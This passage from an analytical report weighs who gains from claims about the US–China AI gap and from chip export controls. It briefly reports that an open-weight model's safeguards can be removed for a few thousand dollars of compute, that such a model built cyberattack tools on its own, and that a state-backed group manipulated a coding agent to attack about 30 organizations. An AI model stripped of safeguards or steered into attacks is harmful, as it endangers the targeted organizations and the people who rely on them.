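The intelligence agencies also serve the president, and some evidence suggests that this affects what they emphasize. Defense One's *US intelligence elevates AI as a top global threat in new report* (2026) found that the 2026 assessment gave AI far more prominence than the previous two, but did not meaningfully discuss its use in disinformation or election interference. Officials had discussed both at length in 2024. In between, the administration had dismantled much of the government's work against disinformation. This evidence is circumstantial, and it concerns what the agencies left out. It doesn't show whether they misjudged China.

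Outsiders press the agencies to sound more alarmed. The National Interest's *What the 2026 Intelligence Assessment Gets Right—and Wrong* (2026) accuses them of underestimating America's adversaries, particularly on cyber risks and Taiwan. In *2026 US Annual Threat Assessment*, Kozlowskyj (2026) expected the assessment to pressure the government to reconsider its research budget cuts. Laboratories and chipmakers would gain more from that than the agencies that wrote the assessment.

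### The House chairs' claim about cybersecurity

On November 20, 2026, two Republican House committee chairs, Andrew Garbarino of the Homeland Security Committee and John Moolenaar of the Select Committee on China, wrote that the assumption that Chinese models are "safely six months behind" no longer holds in critical areas of national security, particularly cybersecurity. The claim appears in the foreword to their joint report on American companies that use Chinese open-weight models (House Homeland Security Committee, 2026).

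Their main evidence concerns Zhipu, the Chinese company also known as Z.AI. In September 2026 an American frontier developer, which they did not name in the foreword, reported that Zhipu's newest open-weight model could build complete cyberattack tools by itself. The model did so about as well as Mythos Preview, an American model that had been considered too dangerous for general release five months earlier.

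By the chairs' own dates, China was about five months behind at this skill. That is slightly less than six months and within the four-to-seven-month range that Britain's AI Security Institute had already found for open-weight models at hacking. The evidence therefore supports a warning that the usual lag offers little protection, but not the impression that China has suddenly caught up.

The chairs have a stronger case on the word "safely". Anyone can download Zhipu's model, and the chairs say that removing its safeguards costs only a few thousand dollars in compute. An American company can refuse to release a dangerous model, but five months later criminals may be able to use a comparable one. Even if the lag stayed the same for years, the danger could grow, because the models at both ends would be more capable. The chairs also point to a series of breaches at South Korean banks in the autumn,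 in which the attacker reportedly used a Chinese hacking tool powered by a DeepSeek model. This is evidence that a model can do harm without being at the frontier.

The comparison with Mythos Preview still needs checking. It came from an American developer, and such companies would gain if customers came to fear Chinese open-weight models. Two months earlier, American and British government testers had found Kimi K3 well behind the best American models at hacking. The chairs add that the National Institute of Standards and Technology called Zhipu's model the most capable open-weight model for cyber operations so far, but that ranking doesn't measure its distance from the best American model. The report's classified annex may contain other evidence, but the public can't weigh it.

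#### The commercial claims

The rest of the investigation was about business. Over seven months the committees obtained documents and briefings from Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, the developer of the coding tool Cursor. *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) reports that the companies were using Chinese models for customer assistance, coding and taking inventory.

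The chairs found that the United States had no open-weight model that could compete on both price and performance. Independent rankings support this, even after Amazon released Ergo. The chairs also found that "much" of China's apparent progress rests on capabilities taken from American models. That finding, like Anthropic's similar claim about distillation, is harder to check.

The chairs compare the models to equipment from Huawei and ZTE. A House committee warned about that equipment in 2012, but small carriers kept buying it because it was cheap and worked, and Congress later had to fund a $5 billion program to remove it. The comparison explains why lawmakers want to act early. But a company can switch models in software, without the physical work of replacing radios on towers, though the chairs say switching can take months. They also argue that a model can be harder to find than the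 equipment, since developers can adapt it, rename it and build it into other products.

Lawmakers gain standing when they expose a threat, and these two committees would gain work from many of the remedies, which include supporting an American alternative and tracking which models companies use. The push for an alternative had begun earlier. The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026) described legislation in September that would promote American open-source models and publicize the risks of Chinese ones. The Jerusalem Post's *US Republicans urge Donald Trump to boost AI to counter China models* reported that two senior House Republicans also urged Trump to back low-cost American models.

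Moolenaar's committee has consistently criticized Chinese AI. In 2025 it concluded that DeepSeek had built its models at least partly on restricted American chips and that its app gave Chinese intelligence a direct route to Americans' data. In the headline of its November 2026 announcement, *Joint Investigation Report* (House Select Committee on China, 2026), the committee accuses China of trying to get American companies "addicted" to Chinese models. Officials in Washington had used the same word for what they hoped to do to China.

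### Officials who supported chip sales

*What the interrogation of Jensen Huang is really all about* (2026) names Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, and Nvidia's Jensen Huang as supporters of selling China weaker chips so that it becomes "addicted" to American technology. Lutnick made the case in July 2025, when the government was about to allow sales of the H20 again. He stressed that the H20 was only Nvidia's fourth-best chip.

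Five months later Trump approved sales of the H200, which has more than six times the H20's processing performance by the measure used in US export rules. The administration still allowed sales only of chips that were behind the best, but it had greatly loosened its definition of "behind". This would have been consistent if Chinese chips had improved sixfold in the meantime, but the administration published no evidence that they had. It also stood to collect a larger share of the revenue from H200 sales than from H20 sales.

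The November 2026 rule on overseas data centers is hard to reconcile with Lutnick's argument. Chinese companies that rent American chips abroad depend on American technology, and Washington can cut them off more easily than if they owned the chips. Someone who wanted China addicted to American technology should have welcomed these rentals, which Lutnick's department had largely tolerated until that November.

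The gap may have been one reason for the change, since it seemed to have narrowed over the previous year. But the investigation of Megaspeed and the pressure on Nvidia would explain the timing at least as well.

David Sacks, the White House's lead adviser on AI, told a conference in Washington in June 2025 that China was perhaps three to six months behind. The White House later said that he meant models, and that Chinese chips were one to two years behind. His figure for models was at the low end of the independent estimates but reasonable.

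A narrow gap is a common argument for keeping chips away from China, but Sacks drew other conclusions from it. He had already used DeepSeek's R1 to argue for lighter regulation, and in June he warned that overregulation would let China get ahead. He also played down the danger of smuggling, arguing that servers with AI chips are huge and heavy. CNAS published its much more worrying estimate of smuggling that same month. Sacks's estimate of the gap held up much better than his reassurance about smuggling, which removed an objection to the chip exports he favored.

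Scott Bessent, the treasury secretary, cited America's lead in AI to defend talks with China. In May 2026, during Trump's visit to Beijing, he announced that the two governments would set up a protocol to keep the most powerful models out of the hands of non-state groups. He said talks were possible "because we are in the lead". America was in the lead, but he offered no evidence that this was why China was willing to talk, and the Chinese government has its own reasons to fear such groups.

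These officials did not contradict each other about who was ahead, but they differed over whether to stress the lead or how narrow it was. Each stressed whichever suited the policy he was defending.

### Contractors

Palantir and Scale AI have more direct stakes, because they sell AI to the armed forces. In August 2025 the Army signed an agreement that lets it buy up to $10 billion of Palantir's products over ten years. Scale AI, which prepares training data and builds AI tools for military planners, won a Pentagon agreement in 2025 worth up to about $100 million.

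The best-known claim by someone with ties to Palantir is Jacob Helberg's statement that China is racing towards AGI. The evidence supports this for some Chinese companies but not for the government. Alexandr Wang made bolder claims as head of Scale AI. He told Congress that China was spending three times as much on AI as the United States. That can't be right for private investment, which Stanford HAI put at about $109 billion in the United States and $9 billion in China in 2024. To make up the difference, the Chinese government would have had to spend more than $300 billion on AI that year, about twice what the state put into chips in a decade. Wang may have meant only government or military spending. In that case the claim might be true, but it would be weak evidence of which country was ahead.

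In January 2025 Wang also said that DeepSeek had about 50,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips and could not admit it because of the export controls. The Pentagon later gave the same total but described the chips as Hopper chips "of various types". The Hopper family includes the H100, which American companies were not allowed to sell to China, but also weaker models that Nvidia designed to be legal to sell there. Wang was roughly right about the quantity, but he implied that all the chips violated the controls.

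Anthropic was also a contractor, and its case is a reason not to assume that defense money fully explains what contractors say about China. It won a $200 million Pentagon contract in July 2025. When the Pentagon asked it to waive its restrictions on autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance, it refused, and the Pentagon designated it a supply-chain risk. A company that talked about China only to win military contracts would probably have agreed.

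The Pentagon's leaders had just declared that speed was what mattered, yet in this dispute they chose to shut out a leading American developer over the terms of use. They may have had good reasons for wanting full control of what they buy, but they evidently did not think the race with China was so close that they needed every good American model.

### Jake Sullivan's six months

Jake Sullivan was President Biden's national security adviser when the United States introduced its chip controls in 2022 and now teaches at Harvard. At a forum there on October 5, 2026, he put the American lead at "six months or so". The Harvard Crimson's *Jake Sullivan, Ylli Bajraktari Warn of Narrowing Gap in AI Development* (2026) reports that he credited the lead largely to America's access to advanced chips.

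Sullivan's estimate was good. Raschka measured Kimi K3 as 95 days behind when Moonshot published the model's weights, which it had planned to do on July 27. Sullivan spoke 70 days after that. If no better Chinese model had come out in between, the lag had grown to about 165 days, or nearly five and a half months.

Sullivan no longer has a budget to defend, but he still has a reputation to protect, and his policy worked if the controls produced the lead. Yet six months is modest by the standard he set in September 2022, when he said that it was no longer enough to stay a couple of generations ahead in such technologies and that the United States needed "as large of a lead as possible". Someone who only wanted to protect his reputation would have quoted a longer lead, and CAISI's estimate of eight months for DeepSeek V4 was available.

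His explanation is weaker than his estimate. He said that China makes only about 4% as many chips as Nvidia, but that smuggling and remote access raise its effective share to nearly 40%. On those numbers, about nine-tenths of China's supply comes from getting around the controls. He helped design the controls, so this admission is partly against his interest. The admission also makes it harder to credit the controls with the lead, though they may still have helped by making chips more expensive and their supply less reliable.

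The other speaker, Ylli Bajraktari, runs the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank that continues the work of the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which he also led. He agreed that America was ahead in frontier models but called the race increasingly "neck and neck". An organization that exists to make the United States more competitive has a reason to describe the race as close, and his phrase includes no number to check. Taken literally, the phrase was wrong that evening, when China's lag was probably more than five months. It was closer to the truth a month later, after Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro.

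## Judging what policy advocates say for and against export controls

Many claims about the gap come from people who neither sell chips nor build frontier models. Most of them work at think tanks, and most are arguing for or against export controls. Supporters of the controls are right that China is a long way behind in chips, and skeptics are right that its models have stayed close anyway. They mainly disagree about how Chinese AI would have developed without the controls, which nobody can observe.

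### The case for controls

David Feith, a fellow at the Hudson Institute who used to oversee technology policy at the National Security Council, made the case for export controls in his June 2026 Senate testimony, *AI and the American Dream*. He granted that China has world-class engineers, plenty of energy and a government able to direct resources to AI. But he expected compute to decide the competition, because a developer with more chips can train larger models, run more experiments and serve more users.

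By his figures, China is badly short of computing power. He put Nvidia's leading chips at five to eight times as powerful as Huawei's best, and said Huawei's newest chip was still behind the H100, which dates from 2022. He also cited an Institute for Progress estimate that Huawei would produce computing capacity equal to 62,000 to 160,000 Nvidia B300 chips in 2026, compared with about 6.89 million for the United States.

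Feith gives the controls much of the credit. Since 2019 the United States has worked with the Netherlands to keep extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which print the finest circuits on chips, out of China. He thinks chipmaking equipment may be the most important part of the policy, because a finished chip adds to China's compute today, but the machines would let China make its own chips for years.

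Matt Pottinger, deputy national security adviser from 2019 to 2021, had made a similar case to the House Foreign Affairs Committee that January. *Winning the AI Arms Race Against the Chinese Communist Party* (Pottinger, 2026) relied more on statements by Chinese experts. At a conference a few days earlier, Lin Junyang of Alibaba had said there was at most a 20% chance that the world's leading AI company would be Chinese within five years, because of the shortage of compute. Yao Shunyu of Tencent had called production capacity the main bottleneck.

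These remarks are better evidence than an American think tank's estimate, because a company's scientists don't usually gain by telling an audience they are behind. They might gain a little if it persuaded the Chinese government to let them import more chips. Gregory Allen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) made the same point about the H20, saying that all the best Chinese AI companies agreed that buying it would help them (Export Compliance Daily, 2025).

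But not all the pessimism Pottinger quoted has held up. Tang Jie of Zhipu told the same conference that the gap might be widening, yet by Raschka's measure, the best Chinese open-weight models got closer to the frontier over the following ten months.

Pottinger is least convincing when he likens selling China H200s to selling it the propulsion systems of American nuclear submarines, or to helping its military with biological warfare. He assumes the chips matter as much as those things do, which is what he needed to show.

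The two testimonies are also less independent than they look. Both repeat a forecast by Chris McGuire, a former US official, that Nvidia's best chip will be 17 times as powerful as Huawei's by 2027. McGuire made it in *China's AI Chip Deficit*, an article for the Council on Foreign Relations.

### How a wide gap and a narrow gap can both support controls

Supporters tend to treat a wide gap as proof that the controls work and a narrow gap as proof that the United States needs more of them. Measuring the gap can't test the policy if supporters count every result in its favor.

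They can reasonably reply that China can be far behind in chips and close behind in models if its developers obtain American chips some other way, copy American models, or get more out of each chip. Feith offered evidence of the first two. He cited an estimate that smugglers had brought China the equivalent of 290,000 to 1.6 million H100s by the end of 2025. The middle figure, 660,000, would be about a third of the country's compute.

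He also described a loophole that the US government seems to have opened by accident. In May 2025 the Trump administration stopped enforcing the AI Diffusion Rule without formally replacing it. Chinese companies still couldn't import Nvidia's advanced Blackwell chips, but their subsidiaries in Malaysia or Singapore apparently could buy them, until the Commerce Department stated a year later that they needed a license. C4ADS (2026), a nonprofit that investigates illicit trade, has since used Chinese government records and trade data to identify three likely routes for restricted Nvidia chips. In one, universities and research institutions buy the chips directly.

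So a narrow gap in models doesn't show that the controls fail where the government enforces them. The trouble is that a supporter can explain away any narrow gap like this, because there will always be some smuggling. What matters for the policy is a difference that includes one unknown:

> effect of the controls = lag with the controls − lag there would have been without them

Independent testers can measure the current gap, but not what it would have been without export controls. If Chinese models are three months behind, the controls may have achieved nothing, or Chinese models might have been ahead without them. Skeptics are therefore mistaken when they treat a narrow gap as proof that the controls failed. The Cipher Brief's *America's AI Strategy Is Fighting the Last War*, published in April 2026, said that the American lead had shrunk to two or three months "despite stringent export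 controls". That estimate was at the low end of the range, and even if it was right, it doesn't show how large the lead would have been without the controls.

A supporter could make the argument testable by saying in advance what would count against it. If leaks explain why Chinese models are so close to American ones, the lag should grow as the United States closes them. The November 2026 rule on overseas data centers should close one. If smuggling also falls sharply and the lag is still about three months at the end of 2027, compute matters less than Feith says. Supporters who expect the controls to take longer should say how long. Paul Triolo, a critic of the controls, reports that some supporters now expect to wait ten years for a clear advantage, though he doesn't name them.

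### The case against controls

#### Self-reliance

Skeptics say the controls are building up the Chinese chip industry, as Huang argues about Huawei. Alvin Wang Graylin, a technology executive turned academic, worked in China for about 20 years, including when the controls arrived. He described the government's response in James Lindsay's *The Myth of the AI Race, With Alvin Wang Graylin*, a Council on Foreign Relations interview from the summer of 2026. He said the government called his friends in the chip industry the day after the controls arrived to offer money and customers, and later made data centers buy some of their chips from Chinese suppliers. According to Graylin, this gave companies whose products had been three to five years behind the revenue to improve them.

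That is one man's account of his friends' experience, but it fits the public record of subsidies. Pottinger told the House that China had set aside nearly $70 billion for its chip industry in December 2025, on top of an estimated $145 billion since 2014. He took this as a sign of desperation. It is also evidence for the skeptics, because at the earlier rate China would have needed about five years to spend $70 billion. (It may still spread the new money over several years.)

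Feith replies that China came to dominate solar panels, batteries, drones and electric cars without any comparable American controls, and that its drive for self-reliance is older than the chip rules. Pottinger adds that a vice chairman of China's chip industry association has said imports would not weaken the country's determination to develop its own technology. These are good arguments against the idea that selling chips would make China stop trying, but they don't show that the controls left the pace of that effort unchanged.

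The skeptics are inconsistent about chipmaking equipment. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF 2025) wrote that controls on chips were hastening China's rise, but it praised controls on the most advanced equipment as a far more effective way to slow China down. An equipment ban gives Chinese engineers as much reason to invent substitutes as a chip ban does. The foundation's position makes sense only if some technologies are so hard to replace that the time China loses outweighs the extra effort it puts into replacing them. Feith says much the same, so part of the disagreement between the two sides is about whether AI chips are that hard to replace.

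#### Efficiency

Graylin also argues that scarce chips forced Chinese developers to find better methods. DeepSeek could buy only weakened versions of Nvidia's chips, so its engineers designed models that needed less compute. He says ten times as much compute might only halve a model's error rate, while a change to one line of code can bring a five- or tenfold gain.

The returns to compute do seem to diminish quickly, judging by how close Kimi K2 Thinking came to GPT-5 with apparently far less of it. But efficiency multiplies compute, and does not replace it:

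> effective compute = compute × efficiency

If an American company learns a Chinese developer's more efficient method, it gets the same proportional gain on a much larger supply of chips. Chinese developers usually publish their models' weights and often explain their methods, so their rivals can learn quickly. Efficiency closes the gap only while Chinese methods are better than American ones.

Graylin's account of DeepSeek also leaves out how much American hardware the company may have had. SemiAnalysis estimated in January 2025 that DeepSeek and its parent company had about 50,000 Hopper chips. If that is right, they had far more American hardware than the story of necessity suggests.

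Graylin gives a more interesting example from 2026, when a Chinese food delivery company released a model with 1.6 trillion parameters. He says the company trained it entirely on a cluster of 50,000 Huawei chips. If he is right, Chinese chips are good enough to train a very large model. He estimates that the model is a few months behind American models, partly because he believes it is about as large as Anthropic's Opus. But size is a poor guide to ability, since the even larger Kimi K3 still trailed the best American models.

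#### Adoption

Other skeptics think the two countries' best models are the wrong thing to compare. In *America is Running the Wrong AI Race*, published by the Stimson Center, Klaassen and McDonald (2026) argue that a country gains more by using good AI throughout its economy than by having the best AI. They say China may be years ahead at this. It installs more industrial robots than the rest of the world combined and has 18 fully automated port terminals, and 260 hospitals use DeepSeek's models. In one survey, 72% of people in China said they trust AI, compared with 32% in the United States.

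The argument is plausible, since most factories and hospitals don't need the best model in the world. But much of the evidence is about automation that predates large language models. Klaassen and McDonald also report that only 40% of American and European companies have integrated AI into their work, without giving a comparable Chinese figure. The commission that advises Congress on China found research suggesting that China had struggled to adopt AI on a large scale.

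Graylin, who also wrote the Cipher Brief article, points to more than 700 million downloads of Alibaba's Qwen models. That figure reflects the models' popularity with developers but not how many people use them, since one developer may download a model many times and another may serve millions of customers from a single copy.

Chips also matter for adoption, because running a model for hundreds of millions of people takes a lot of compute. Klaassen and McDonald concede that semiconductors remain "China's principal constraint", an admission that weakens their case but makes their article more credible.

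### Critics who want slower or more regulated AI

Some skeptics also doubt the Chinese threat because politicians and companies use it to argue against regulating AI. Graylin called it "complete BS" that the United States can't slow down because China won't. He said the Chinese government regulates AI more than Europe does. China's internet regulator has checked 700 or 800 models before release, and Chinese rules require labels on AI-generated content and make developers liable for harm.

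China's progress under these rules is good evidence that a country can regulate AI and stay within months of the frontier, but weaker evidence that the United States could safely slow down. The rules he lists govern what companies offer to the public, not how powerful a model they can train. A mandatory wait between generations of models, like the one Amodei proposed, would be a much heavier burden. The Chinese government has not said it would impose one if the United States did.

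Klaassen and McDonald avoid this problem by arguing that safety rules would help the United States compete. People who distrust AI won't use it, they say, so outside testing and worker protections would speed up adoption. But they don't show that testing would raise trust, and they attribute much of China's higher trust to decades in which technology visibly improved people's lives.

In *A Costly Illusion of Control*, a mid-2025 essay in The Cairo Review, Triolo argued that the controls make a global agreement on AI safety impossible, because no agreement can work without China. He also feared that the Chinese government might act against Taiwan if it believed American companies were close to AGI with chips made there. He recalled that Amodei himself had warned in 2017 that a race between the US and China could create "the perfect storm for safety catastrophes".

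People who want AI regulation benefit when the public sees China as less of a threat, and companies that want no regulation benefit when the public is alarmed about China. But wanting safer AI doesn't determine a person's view of China. According to Triolo, researchers worried about AI's dangers in general came up with the idea of controlling it by restricting chips, and only later did this become a policy aimed at China. Amodei still combines concern about AI's dangers with concern about China.

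### What Chinese state media say

The Chinese government opposes the controls, so its media have a stake in presenting them as unfair and useless. In September 2026 the state-run *Global Times* described both sides of the American debate over slowing AI as trying to contain China. Its article, which the Russian state outlet Sputnik reposted as *US Tug-Of-War to Slow AI Designed to Contain China* (2026), covered Amodei's call for a slowdown and House Speaker Mike Johnson's insistence that a moratorium would make the United States lose its edge over China. Ma Jihua, a telecom analyst, said American companies "all want others to slow down while they keep running".

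This is partly right, because Amodei did ask for tighter chip controls along with the slowdown, and Johnson gave competition with China as his reason. But if speeding up and slowing down both count as containment, nothing the United States did could be evidence against the charge. The article also ignored Americans who oppose the controls, and it quoted Stanford HAI's 2.7% gap without mentioning that the figure comes from Arena votes.

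A *Global Times* article from November, *US pressure on Nvidia exposes bid to curb China's tech progress* (2026), is more useful. Several experts in it called the controversy over Huang a pretext for tighter controls and predicted that pressure would speed up the switch to Chinese chips. But one of them, Chen Jing of the Technology and Strategy Research Institute, estimated that the H20s and H200s already in China could keep companies' current operations going for six to 12 months. He said Chinese chips could already do many of the tasks involved in running a finished model, but training the next generation of models would be harder, because thousands or even tens of thousands of chips have to work together reliably for months.

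His account goes at least partly against the newspaper's interest, since it implies that the controls hurt in the area that matters most for frontier AI. It also agrees with Li's (2026) report in the Taiwanese trade press, *China's AI chip share tops 50%, but Nvidia still rules frontier training*.

The Chinese government's complaints are some evidence against the claim that the controls only help Chinese chipmakers. Its Commerce Ministry objected to the November rule, which it would have had less reason to do if it expected the rule to benefit China. The government may think that the controls hurt Alibaba now and will help Huawei later.

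### What the advocates could gain

#### Supporters

It would reflect badly on both Pottinger and McGuire if export controls turned out to be a mistake. Pottinger was a senior White House official when Trump introduced controls in his first term, and he told the House that they were groundbreaking. McGuire was a technology official on President Biden's National Security Council, according to ChinaTalk's *AI Hardware Net Assessment*.

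Pottinger has also had business and political ties. In *Witness Disclosure Requirement* (2023), a form for a House committee, he reported being a fiduciary of Garnaut Global LLC, a company with an interest in the subject of the hearing, the Chinese Communist Party. The form lists no foreign payments. In January 2025 he and Amodei called for strong controls in The Wall Street Journal's opinion article *Trump Can Keep America's AI Advantage* (2025), so Pottinger and Anthropic should not count as two independent voices. However, he called Trump's decision to sell the H200 "disastrous", a criticism that puts a former Trump official's influence at risk.

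Some of the research money is also connected to Anthropic. The Institute for Security and Technology (IST 2025) disclosed that Open Philanthropy, renamed Coefficient Giving in November 2025, was supporting its project to strengthen the chip controls. The Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* reports that Open Philanthropy's main donor, Dustin Moskovitz, transferred a stake in Anthropic worth about $500 million to his charity the same year. He gave up the chance to profit personally, but the charity will have more to give away if Anthropic does well, and Anthropic benefits from the controls.

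#### Skeptics

Triolo has the clearest commercial ties in this group. He is a partner at DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group, a consulting firm that advises semiconductor companies and others in the AI supply chain, according to The Wire China's *Paul Triolo*. His Cairo Review biography says he manages the firm's relationships with several AI companies and has taken part in unofficial talks with China on export controls. The controls may cost his clients money, and he needs to stay welcome in China. The same work gives him knowledge that most American commentators lack, such as what Chinese officials said at a closed meeting in Paris when they introduced their AI safety institute.

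Graylin discloses no current business in China, though two decades of work there will have left him with friends and contacts. He and Triolo are both fellows at the Asia Society's Center for China Analysis and have written together, so their agreement is not independent confirmation.

*The China Chip Strategy That Is Backfiring on America*, by ITIF's president (Castro, 2026), repeated the foundation's case against the chip controls, and a note below it states that the foundation's supporters include corporations. ITIF's combination of policies would suit a company like Nvidia, which wants to sell finished chips to China and would benefit if Chinese competitors could not buy the machines to make their own. It would not suit the American companies that make those machines.

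#### Why funding is a poor guide

An institute's funding rarely predicts what its scholars will say about export controls. CSIS employs Allen, who defends the controls, but it also published *The Limits of Chip Export Controls in Meeting the China Challenge*, which argues that they are driving a national effort in China to become independent of Western chips. The Council on Foreign Relations employs McGuire, and it also gave Graylin half an hour to argue against views like McGuire's.

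The public also sees only some of advocates' funding. *Big Ideas and Big Money* (Freeman and Cleveland-Stout, 2025) introduced a database of funding for the 50 leading American think tanks, with a transparency score for each. It covers money from foreign governments, the US government and Pentagon contractors, so it can miss the foundations and technology companies that matter most to this debate. Responsible Statecraft, a magazine from the same institute as the database, found that 89% of think-tank witnesses before the House Foreign Affairs Committee from 2021 to 2024 worked for organizations with foreign government funding, and that more than half of those witnesses disclosed none of it.

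### How the advocates' predictions have fared

The table gives three predictions from each side.

| Who and when | Prediction | Result by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| McGuire, December 2025 | Nvidia's best chip will be 17 times as powerful as Huawei's by 2027 | Too early to tell |
| Pottinger, January 2026 | H200 sales will help "supercharge" China's military | Limited sales, and no public evidence of the effect |
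| Feith, June 2026 | Huawei will make 1% to 2% as much computing capacity as the United States in 2026 | About right, judging by reported output |
| Brookings, August 2025 | Denying China chips will build up its own industry and weaken American leadership | First half partly right, second half not so far |
| Triolo, mid-2025 | The shortage of chips in China will ease as domestic supply grows | Had not eased |
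| Triolo, mid-2025 | Washington will take "major and harsh" action against Chinese AI within months | Washington mostly loosened its rules |

Perry World House's *U.S. Semiconductors and China's AI Military Ambitions* allows a rough check of Feith's forecast. It reports that Huawei will make about 750,000 of its newest AI chips in 2026. If each is between a fifth and an eighth as powerful as a B300, together they equal about 94,000 to 150,000 B300s, or 1.4% to 2.2% of the American total. Perry World House puts the share below 1%, perhaps because it measures power differently. Both Huawei's output and the American total are estimates, but Huawei would be a close competitor only if they were wrong by a very large factor.

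Pottinger and Graylin were too certain about the H200. Pottinger expected sales to transform the Chinese military, but Feith said that none of the chips had arrived by April. That summer Graylin said China had decided not to buy them. *Global Times* then reported that Nvidia had shipped $2.4 billion worth of Hopper products to China in its fiscal third quarter, which ended in October. That is about half of what Nvidia earned from the H20 in the quarter when the US government restricted it. Chinese companies evidently wanted the chips, and their own government was holding up many more in Hong Kong.

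The Brookings forecast, from *How overly aggressive bans on AI chip exports to China can backfire* (2025), has the best record on the skeptics' side. TechNode's *Nvidia's China AI-chip share falls to 34% as Huawei reaches 28%* (2026) reports the research firm IDC's market shares for the first half of 2026, and Li reported in July that Chinese suppliers together had passed 50%. But Chinese companies gain share when either government keeps Nvidia out, even if their chips have not improved. American companies were still ahead in chips and models in December. A later Brookings commentary declared the United States out of the Chinese AI chip market, which was premature given Nvidia's shipments that autumn.

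Triolo didn't say when the shortage would ease, so he may yet be right, but Chinese chips still had long waiting lists in November 2026. He did better with another forecast in the same essay, that China already had enough compute for at least two more generations of models. Moonshot and DeepSeek have both released much stronger models since then, though China may have smuggled or rented some of the compute they used.

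Triolo knew the Chinese side of the subject unusually well, but his forecast about his own government in Washington is the clearest failure in the table. Within months of his essay, the administration approved sales of the H20 and then the H200. It did briefly extend its restrictions to the subsidiaries of blacklisted companies, but Feith says it shelved that rule after China threatened to retaliate.

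## Testing whether a claim follows its maker's interest

Nearly everyone whose claims the earlier sections examined stood to gain from being believed, and most made claims that suited their interests. This tells us little about whether the claims were true or sincere, because a convenient claim can be true, or false but sincerely believed. Telling these cases apart takes evidence about the claimant as well as about the gap.

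### Four explanations of a convenient claim

A claim that serves its maker's interest may still be true. If it is, independent tests should support it, and some people who would rather it were false should accept it. OpenAI had a reason to tell the White House in March 2025 that the American lead was narrowing, but tests of DeepSeek's models also suggested that it was.

To show that a claimant is distorting the facts deliberately, a critic needs evidence of what the claimant knew, such as an internal document or a different account given in private. The closest example in the public record on AI is Huang's assurance in May 2025 that there was no evidence of chip diversion, which he gave after learning that the government was investigating one of his customers. Critics often allege deliberate distortion without such evidence. According to *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, officials and AI companies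 "strategically wield" national-security rhetoric against regulation. The article makes a good case that the rhetoric serves them, but that isn't evidence that they disbelieve it.

Motivated reasoning needs no dishonesty. In a 1995 experiment, the economist Linda Babcock and colleagues gave students the same file on a lawsuit, assigned them to opposite sides, and offered a bonus for predicting the judge's award accurately. Students on the plaintiff's side predicted much higher awards than those on the defendant's. The difference was far smaller among students who learned their side only after reading the file, so the stake seems to work mainly by changing how people read evidence. (This is also a reason for a reader who favors some policy to look at the measurements first.)

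One sign of motivated reasoning is a position that shifts in the right direction but not far enough, as the Air Force's did on Soviet missiles. Motivated reasoning can easily influence judgments about AI. Rendall and colleagues describe assessments of AI capabilities as imprecise and often inaccurate, and expect different parties to reach different conclusions about the balance of power.

Finally, people who already believed the claim may have sought out the job, or an employer may have hired them for believing it. Everyone in an institute can then be honest while its reports still follow its funders' interests. The best evidence for this explanation is that someone held the belief before having a stake in it. Amodei warned about the dangers of a US–China race in 2017, about four years before he co-founded Anthropic, so his concern about AI safety did not come from the company's finances.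 But his support for chip controls, the position that suits Anthropic, is not as well documented that far back.

*Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (Belsunces Gonçalves, 2025) describes hype as something people use deliberately to win money and influence, but which also builds shared belief among investors, researchers and officials. An exaggeration can therefore start as a sales pitch and become the sincere opinion of people who heard it. The paper assumes from the outset that hype is used deliberately, so it is not evidence about any particular speaker. Its more useful point is that promises about AGI concern a future so vague that almost nobody can check them now. Readers can't yet test a claim about who will reach AGI first, though they can examine the person making it.

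### How much a stake should change a reader's mind

A claim is informative only if the claimant would have been less likely to make it had it been false:

> odds after hearing the claim = odds before × (chance of making the claim if it is true ÷ chance of making it if it is false)

Suppose a chip seller would deny smuggling 95% of the time if there were none and 80% of the time if there were some. (These numbers are invented.) A denial then multiplies the odds that there is no smuggling by 0.95 ÷ 0.80, or about 1.2, so it is weak evidence. Now suppose the seller would admit to smuggling 20% of the time if there were some and 1% of the time if there were none. An admission then multiplies the odds of smuggling by 20.

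Statements against interest deserve extra trust because people have little reason to make them unless they are true. A claim that serves its maker's interest is nearly worthless as evidence, since the maker would probably say it whether or not it was true, but that doesn't make it evidence for the opposite. A reader who distrusts Huang's denial of smuggling can check the trade data and court cases, but the denial itself is no reason to conclude that smuggling is enormous.

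### Whether claims moved when stakes did

The best test is whether a claim changes when the claimant's stake changes and the facts do not. This is hard to test with AI because the facts change every month. The clearest case is from the autumn of 2025, when Huang went from saying America was well ahead to saying China was about to win within about a week, a switch that no new measurement explains. In another case, the Trump administration first described the H20 as safely behind the best chips, then five months later said the same of the much stronger H200, without published evidence that Chinese chips had caught up. Both cases count against the idea that these people merely had fixed beliefs that happened to suit their jobs, and both fit either distortion or motivated reasoning.

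Anthropic's stake in chip controls never changed much, but the company came under export controls itself. *The China Clause* (Zhou, 2026) reports that in June 2026 the Commerce Department put worldwide export restrictions on Anthropic's models Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and that the company cut off all customers until the department lifted them. A month later Anthropic was still asking for tighter controls on China. This is only mild evidence in its favor, because chip controls weaken its competitors, while controls on models stop its own sales.

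Outsiders can easily misjudge a company's stake, as an open letter from July 2026 also shows. Huang led the letter, which urged Washington not to restrict open-weight models. Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026) reports that Anthropic was the only frontier developer that declined to sign. Nvidia's position fits its stake, because people need chips to run open-weight models whoever built them. Anthropic's refusal fits its stake too, because it sells access to closed models and restrictions on Chinese open-weight models would have protected its prices. But its American rivals, which also sell such access, would have had the same protection, and they backed the letter.

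When a claim seems to go against its maker's interest, an outsider can nearly always find a second interest that explains it after the fact. Perhaps the maker wanted to stay on good terms with its main chip supplier, or to protect its own open-weight models. If every exception is explained this way, the theory that claims follow interests can never be proved wrong. It is better to write down which claim the maker's interests would favor before looking at the claim itself.

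Statements against interest need similar care, because a remark that hurts a speaker with one audience may help with another. Amodei's remark that people had overstated DeepSeek's threat weakened his case for chip controls but reassured his customers. Anthropic has told investors that a Chinese state-backed group manipulated its Claude Code tool to attack about 30 organizations in 2025 and succeeded in a few cases. Admitting this misuse could hurt sales, but it supports the company's warnings about China, and Zhou points out that Anthropic itself attributed the attacks to the group.

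### What the companies tell investors

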